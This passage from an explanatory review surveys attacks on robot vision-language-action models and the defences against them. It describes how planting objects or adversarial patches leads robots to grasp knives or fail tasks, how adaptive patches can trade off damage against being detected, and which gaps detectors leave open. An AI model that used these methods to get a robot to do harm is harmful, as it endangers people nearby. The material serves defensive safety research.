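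They repeated the test with π0 on a real Franka arm, with 100 trials per instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip was disconnected and the cigarette was unlit.

| Task pair (real robot) | Safe version completed | Hazardous version completed |
|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% | 25% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% |
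| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 41% |
| Mean | 46.0% | 39.6% |

The instructions in these cases asked for the hazard, so they are not grounding errors, but they show what would happen after one. If a model mistook a fork for a plug, nothing it had learned from safe demonstrations would stop it from putting the fork in the socket. Training on examples of refusal cut the mean for hazardous tasks to 0.4%, but those examples paired refusal with a hazardous instruction. A robot that picked up the wrong object after a harmless instruction would not get that cue.

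A model's failure to complete a hazardous task is poor evidence that it was being cautious, and the same is true of Failed Persistence under contradictory instructions. In simulation, π0 reached the commit point in 61% of hazardous rollouts, almost twice as often as it completed the task. That figure may overstate the danger, because a rollout counts as reaching the commit point even if the gripper in the critical region is empty.

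### Planting a hazard in the robot's path

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured harm under attack. The attacker adds one object to the scene, such as a knife, where the arm is likely to touch or grasp it, and doesn't tamper with the instruction or the camera feed. After each rollout, the software moves the object about a centimetre toward the nearest point on the gripper's path, or toward the place where the gripper closed, and it stops when the robot performs the specified harmful action or after ten adjustments. The attacker must be able to run the model but doesn't need its weights.

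In simulation, the attack succeeded in 64.9% of trials on OpenVLA and 95.5% on π0.5. The initial placement alone triggered the harmful behaviour in 39% to 57% of trials, depending on the model, so the adjustments account for much of the effect. In most of the unsafe rollouts, the robot was working on its task or had completed it. In some scenarios, it turned to the planted object instead and completed almost none of its tasks, which is the closest of these results to a grounding error that leads to a dangerous act.

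More capable models were more vulnerable to the attack. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, but the attack succeeded against OpenVLA-OFT in 90.5% of trials. Weaker models have also been found to fail more dangerously. Both findings could be true if weaker models cause more accidental collisions, while more capable ones more reliably reach the place where somebody has put a hazard.

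Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5, with a knife on the target object and cups along the arm's path. The robots grasped the knife in two of the three tasks and knocked over cups in two. The attack success rate was above 80%, with ten trials per task. These events are hazardous, but not all of them are harmful, because a robot can often set a cup upright again and grasping a knife does not by itself injure anyone. In the real-robot patch trials, researchers recorded erratic movement and failed tasks but not contact force or damage.

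All of these measurements come from simulators or supervised laboratory trials. Only accident records could show how often VLA models have injured people or broken things in ordinary use.

### What keeps many errors harmless

Ordinary engineering limits, such as a cap on arm speed, can keep a grounding error from causing an injury. A moving arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², so halving its speed cuts the energy available in a collision to a quarter. A slower arm also travels less far before anything can stop it. With a half-second delay, an arm moving at 20 cm per second travels 10 cm, while one moving at 5 cm per second travels 2.5 cm.

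The limit has to apply to the right quantity. In SafeVLA-Bench, joint torque never came near its limit of 87 newton-metres, yet contact force exceeded 200 newtons in 12% of LIBERO rollouts and 40% of RoboCasa-365 rollouts. That torque limit would have prevented none of those contacts. A limit on speed or contact force would be more likely to help.

Emergency stops help when there is time to use them. In HazardArena, a supervisor watched every real trial with a stop button within reach. The supervisor could prevent a slow knife handover but couldn't react to a force that lasts 0.05 seconds. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that detecting a problem prevents harm only if there is still time to intervene and intervening is physically possible.

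A simple automatic guard can act faster than a person. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, studied simulated robots that navigate buildings by following written directions. In a simulator that lets robots slide along whatever they hit, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included contact with an obstacle. When collisions blocked the robot instead, success fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. Adding a guard then cut the number of collision steps by 62% to 98% and raised success by 7 to 29 points.

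Many of the remaining errors are harmless because a robot that misses a can or pushes a bowl aside can try again. But neither trying again nor limiting speed and force helps when the danger lies in what the robot is holding. A robot that has mistaken bleach for water can pour it gently into a glass within those limits.

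## Which defences have been shown to work?

Limits on speed and force do not correct grounding errors, so researchers have also tried to remove attacks from the image, detect them, or train models to withstand them. A useful defence must not impair the robot's performance on ordinary tasks. It should also withstand an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the patch to evade it. Without such a test, a defence may appear to work only because the patches used were not designed to evade it.

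### Cleaning up the image

The simplest defences alter every camera image before it reaches the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, added noise masks faint patterns, and bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale. Pixels of 120 and 124 both become 109, so a change of 4, the limit in *FreezeVLA*, usually disappears, though about one such change in nine crosses a rounding boundary and grows to about 36. A patch that changes a pixel from 40 to 220 is almost unaffected, because those values become 36 and 219.

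Wang and colleagues tried four existing techniques, including JPEG compression, as defences against their patches for OpenVLA and concluded that the patches got past most of them. Han and colleagues tested defences against DURA, an attack that produces natural-looking patches. Under the strongest compression they tried, the failure rate in simulation was still 90% for OpenVLA and 100% for π0-FAST. With rounding or added noise, it was 98% to 100%. These figures are probably for white-box patches, since patches built from queries made OpenVLA fail in only 86% of rollouts even without a defence.

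Neither study adapted its patches to the clean-up, so the defence failed even against attackers who had not planned for it. Han and colleagues do not report how the robots performed on cleaned images without a patch, so some of the remaining failures may come from the compression itself, which would be a further drawback.

### Comparing the arm in the image with the arm's sensors

A robot's joint sensors measure where its arm is without using the camera, so a printed patch can't change their readings. Wang, Xu and Li (November 2026) used this fact to build a detector in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They had noticed that patches that work across many tasks distort how the model represents the robot, either by producing arm-like features where there is no arm or by weakening the features of the real one. The original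 patch study had already suggested checking joint positions as a defence.

The detector first calculates which cells of the image grid the arm should cover, using the joint readings, the known shape of the wrist and gripper, and the calibrated position of the camera.

Next it estimates where the vision encoder represents an arm. From clean training images, the researchers calculated the typical features of cells that show the arm and of cells that show background. The software scores each new cell by how much better it fits the first group, and turns the scores into weights w that add up to 1. The discrepancy is

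D = √(Σₖ wₖ · dₖ²),

where dₖ is the distance from cell k to the nearest cell that the arm should cover. If 95% of the weight lies on the arm and 5% lies two cells away, D is √(0.05 × 4), or 0.45. If a patch eight cells away attracts 60% of the weight and the rest stays on the arm, D is √(0.6 × 64), or 6.2.

When D exceeds a threshold, the software responds without stopping the robot. It finds the pixels that contribute most to D, leaving out the region where the arm should be. It then blocks attention to the most suspicious cells inside the vision encoders, one at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the number of blocked cells reaches a limit.

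The table gives success rates in simulation under VLA-Hijack, with 100 rollouts per suite. The researchers built the patches on LIBERO-Spatial alone.

| Suite | OpenVLA, no patch | OpenVLA, patch | OpenVLA, patch and defence | π0, no patch | π0, patch | π0, patch and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 78% | 0% | 64% | 95% | 12% | 84% |
| Object | 73% | 0% | 73% | 95% | 25% | 97% |
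| Goal | 68% | 1% | 70% | 93% | 40% | 94% |
| Long | 53% | 7% | 42% | 85% | 8% | 82% |

The defence restored most of the lost performance. The largest remaining gaps were for OpenVLA on Spatial and Long. Against seven other attacks on OpenVLA, mean success with the defence was 60–65%, close to the 68% without a patch.

Without a patch, mean success was 68% for OpenVLA and 92% for π0, whether or not the defence was on. The researchers chose the detection threshold without using any attack, so that random-noise patches would trigger it in fewer than 5% of images. The defence then flagged 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. At the higher rate, a rollout of 100 clean images would have an 82% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. Each alarm only hides a few cells, but false alarms would be a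 serious problem if they stopped the robot. The paper calls the method lightweight but gives no timings.

On a real WidowX arm that had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without the patch, 5 of 20 with the patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The detector flagged the attack in all 20 defended trials. The test covered only one task and one patch, and the paper gives no false-alarm count for the real arm.

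Joint readings matter most when the attack looks natural. Wang, Xu and Li measured how often a detector scores an attacked image higher than a clean one, where 50% is chance. On optimised patches for OpenVLA, their method averaged 99% or more, and Deep kNN, an older detector that uses only image features, averaged 94% to 99%. When the researchers added a second, ordinary-looking robot arm to the image, Deep kNN fell to 78%, while their method scored 97%.

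### Can an attacker get around the detector?

Wang, Xu and Li ran two adaptive attacks against OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial. Both started from the largest-error patch and added a penalty to its loss. One penalised changes to the features of the real arm, and the other penalised D itself:

L = L_attack + λ · D.

With a small λ, the patch still disrupted the task, but the detector caught it. With a large λ, the patch was harder to detect but did little more damage than random noise. This is better evidence than most VLA defences have, though it covers only one attack objective, one model and one suite. An attacker with a different objective might find a better trade-off between damage and detectability.

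Some attacks would probably go undetected without any such effort. An altered instruction leaves the image and the joint readings in agreement, so the misspelling that sends a bowl to the plate instead of the stove would raise no alarm. A patch could also change how the model represents an object without affecting the arm's features. The researchers acknowledge this gap, but argue that such a patch needs more knowledge of the task and may transfer less well. The TRAP patches that made GraspVLA select a knife instead of a carrot may be of this kind, but the researchers did not test the defence against them.

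A sticker on the arm itself is another likely gap. The cells it covers are where the arm should be, so they add nothing to D, and the search for suspicious cells skips them. In the placement tests, every patch was at least one cell away from the arm, but VLA-Fool's patch sits on the arm, and Tae and Lee's simulates a sticker on the gripper.

The detector therefore protects better against patches that disrupt movement than against grounding attacks in the strict sense. It also can't correct a model that ignores the instruction even without an attack. Counterfactual Action Guidance and Pathway-Separated Guidance address that problem, but their developers tested them on new instructions and moved objects, not on attacks.

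Calculating where the arm should appear also requires the camera to stay where it was calibrated. After a simulated shift of 5°, the detector distinguished shifted images from normal ones about 95% of the time. It is therefore useful for detecting that the camera has been knocked, but hiding cells would not correct the view.

### Covering parts of the image

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the arm's known position, but looks for a patch in the model's attention. Every 20 steps, it finds regions that keep attracting attention for reasons other than the arm's position. It tries up to nine edits on each region, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings, and runs OpenVLA on every version. It favours edits that reduce attention to the region and make the model more certain of its next action. An edit must also produce roughly the same attention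 over the rest of the image as a different kind of edit does.

The defence raised OpenVLA's mean success in simulation from 0% to 52.9% under the largest-error patch. With the same settings, OpenVLA reached 38% to 55% across four attacks. Success for NORA, another VLA model, rose only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

The defence often damaged the view when there was no attack to remove. Mean success on clean images fell only from 68.8% to 67.5%, but on the long tasks in LIBERO-Long it fell from 10 of 20 rollouts to 6 of 20. That sample is small, but successes also fell in two controls with harmless patches, from 26 to 11 of 60 with a scrambled patch and from 32 to 17 of 60 with a grey one.

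With the defence, the average step took 0.55 seconds, about twice as long as without it, but each full search took 5.9 seconds. A robot would have to pause that long every 20 steps or keep moving on old decisions. Zhu and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could try to spread the model's attention more evenly, so that no region stood out.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defends against patches without searching for them. It uses a fixed set of masks, chosen so that any patch up to a certain size fits completely under at least one of them. The model predicts an action with one mask in place, then again with each possible second mask added. The system accepts the first prediction only if every second mask leaves it nearly unchanged.

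Suppose the patch is on the left, and the model would move the gripper by +0.10 if the patch were hidden. With a mask in the middle, the patch is still visible and the model predicts −0.80. Adding a second mask on the left changes the prediction to +0.10, so the system rejects −0.80. With the left mask first, the model predicts +0.10 and adding other masks barely changes this, so the system accepts +0.10. Because one of the second masks always hides the patch, any accepted action must be close to one the model would have predicted with the patch hidden.

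This argument holds for any pattern inside the permitted area, so knowing the defence does not help an attacker. However, it covers only patches that fit within a square of fixed size in each protected camera view. If no prediction passes, the system falls back on one without a guarantee. The tolerance comes from clean rollouts, and a looser tolerance rejects fewer clean rollouts but permits larger deviations.

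The certificate also guarantees only consistency, not that the robot does the task correctly. If the model would take the wrong bowl on a clean image, the system can certify that action. Guaranteeing success requires also assuming that the model would complete the task with the masks in place.

Each decision takes between K + 2 and 1 + K(K + 1) runs of the model, where K is the number of masks. With nine masks, for example, that is 11 to 91 runs, or about 2 to 15 seconds at OpenVLA's usual speed if the computer handles them one at a time.

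### Training the vision encoder against patches

Training moves the cost to the period before deployment. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the paper that introduced EDPA, also proposes fine-tuning OpenVLA's vision encoder on patched images. The loss has two parts:

L = ½ · ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ · ‖E(v⁺) − E₀(v)‖².

Here E is the encoder during fine-tuning, E₀ is the original encoder, v is a clean image and v⁺ is the same image with a patch. The first part keeps the features of clean images unchanged, and the second pulls the features of patched images toward those clean features. Training keeps optimising the patch and starts a new one every 1,000 steps, so the encoder can't memorise one pattern. The language model stays unchanged.

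The table gives failure rates in simulation. The means are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Mean, original encoder | Mean, fine-tuned encoder | Spatial, fine-tuned | Long, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% | 17.9% | 49.0% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% | 19.4% | 50.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 39.4% | 91.2% |
| Wrong direction | 97.4% | 61.4% | 46.6% | 86.7% |
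| Largest error | 97.4% | 78.3% | 65.4% | 97.4% |

Fine-tuning removed almost all the harm done by random noise but lowered performance on clean tasks by about 1.5 percentage points. Optimised patches remained dangerous, especially on long tasks. Benign patches no longer did visible damage, so nearly all the remaining harm must come from the optimised patterns themselves.

The reported tests do not show whether the researchers rebuilt the patches against the fine-tuned encoder. If they reused patches built on the original encoder, an attacker with access to the new one could probably build more effective patches, and the table overstates the protection.

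### Seventeen disturbances in four modalities

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to withstand a wider range of disturbances. ICLR 2026 accepted the study under the title *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*. The study's 17 disturbances affect the camera image, the instruction, the surroundings or the action on its way to the motors. The table shows the average LIBERO success rate for each of these four groups before and after the training.

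| What the disturbance affects | Examples | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (5 types) | Noise, constant bias, sudden spikes | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Camera image (6 types) | Dead pixels, blur, rotation | 62.6% | 90.0% |
| Surroundings (3 types) | External force, extra objects, lighting | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Instruction (3 types) | New wording, distracting text | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| All 17 | | 62.6% | 76.6% |
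| None | | 96.0% | 95.5% |

The study's main finding is that actions are the most fragile modality. Action noise equal to 2.5% of the range reduced π0's success to 52.4%, and at 5% the robot failed completely. Guo and colleagues attribute this to mistakes accumulating in a model trained only on recorded demonstrations. The ranking depends partly on which disturbances they chose and how strong they made them. The lowest single score, 20.8%, came from dead camera pixels.

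The new method trains the model in two ways. For actions, it searches for the small error in a demonstrated movement that raises the training loss most, then trains on that movement as well as the original. For inputs, it alters the image or instruction and asks for the same action as before. At each update, the software picks the alteration i with the highest value of

rᵢ + α · √(log n / nᵢ),

where rᵢ is how much that alteration has recently raised the loss, n is the number of updates so far and nᵢ is how often the software has already picked i. The second term gives rarely used alterations a chance. With α = 1 after 100 updates, an alteration with a reward of 0.5 and 50 uses scores 0.80, while one with a reward of 0.3 and five uses scores 1.26, so the software picks the latter. Without this rule, average success was 69.3% instead of 76.6%.

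Almost 70% of the total improvement came from the six image disturbances, and nearly half came from dead pixels and random image noise alone. Under adversarial prompts, the test closest to a text attack, success rose only from 79.2% to 80.2%. Protection against one kind of disturbance may do nothing for the others. BYOVLA, an older method that edits distracting regions out of the image, raised success under image disturbances by an average of 4.0 percentage points but brought no measurable gain under other kinds of disturbance.

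With 25 demonstrations of picking up a bowl, the new method succeeded 92.5% of the time under disturbances on a real Fairino FR5 arm, compared with 37.5% for π0. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 95.0% and 65.0%. Both models succeeded every time when undisturbed.

None of the 17 disturbances is an optimised patch, and Guo and colleagues did not attack the finished model with knowledge of its training. OpenVLA-OFT also performed well under random image noise, but it failed in most rollouts when an attacker chose the pixel changes. The results support using this training against faulty cameras, worn motors and unusual wording, but they do not show how well it would work against an attacker.

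### Limits on what the robot may do

Another approach accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong and restricts the consequences. SafeVLA does this through constrained training. The policy maximises its expected reward R while keeping an expected safety cost C, which counts events such as collisions, below a limit d. A standard way to solve such a problem is to maximise

R − λ · (C − d)

and to raise λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose a fast policy has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 3, a careful one has 0.8 and 0.5, and the limit is 1. With λ = 0.02 the fast policy scores higher, 0.86 against 0.81. With λ = 0.1 the careful one does, 0.85 against 0.70.

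The limit applies to the average over the training situations, not to every movement. A patch creates inputs that training may never have covered, so a robot that was careful in training may not be careful under attack. The limit also covers only events that the designers listed. If they listed only collisions, it does not cover carrying the wrong bowl to the plate.

A motion filter checks each command just before the robot carries it out and changes it as little as necessary. One common rule limits the speed toward an obstacle:

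speed ≤ k · (distance − margin).

With k = 2 per second and a margin of 2 cm, a gripper may approach a glass at up to 8 cm per second when it is 6 cm away, but at only 2 cm per second when it is 3 cm away. If the model outputs an approach speed of 20 cm per second, the filter reduces it without changing sideways movement.

The filter needs the glass's position. If that position comes from the camera image that an attacker has altered, the filter may fail together with the model, so a separate depth sensor or laser scanner is safer. Grasping is a harder problem because the robot has to touch the target, which the filter must therefore exempt from the rule. If the model's choice of target determines the exemption, the filter will exempt a knife that the model has mistaken for a carrot.

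Caps on speed and force don't depend on recognising objects. If they run in a separate controller, an attacker who knows about them still can't lift them by changing the image or the instruction. They do slow the robot's work and sometimes block a task that needs firm contact. They also can't stop the robot from choosing the wrong bowl, because collision limits only restrict distance, speed and force, and the right choice depends on what the instruction means in that scene.

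### What the safety rules require

The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand external influences where the risks call for it, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against accidental or intentional corruption. The regulation does not mention adversarial patches, so whether a printed pattern counts as a foreseeable attempt is open to interpretation. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, but the task of a robot sold to follow any household instruction may be so broad that carrying the wrong bowl still falls within it. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, gained cybersecurity requirements in its 2025 revision, insofar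 as security affects safety.
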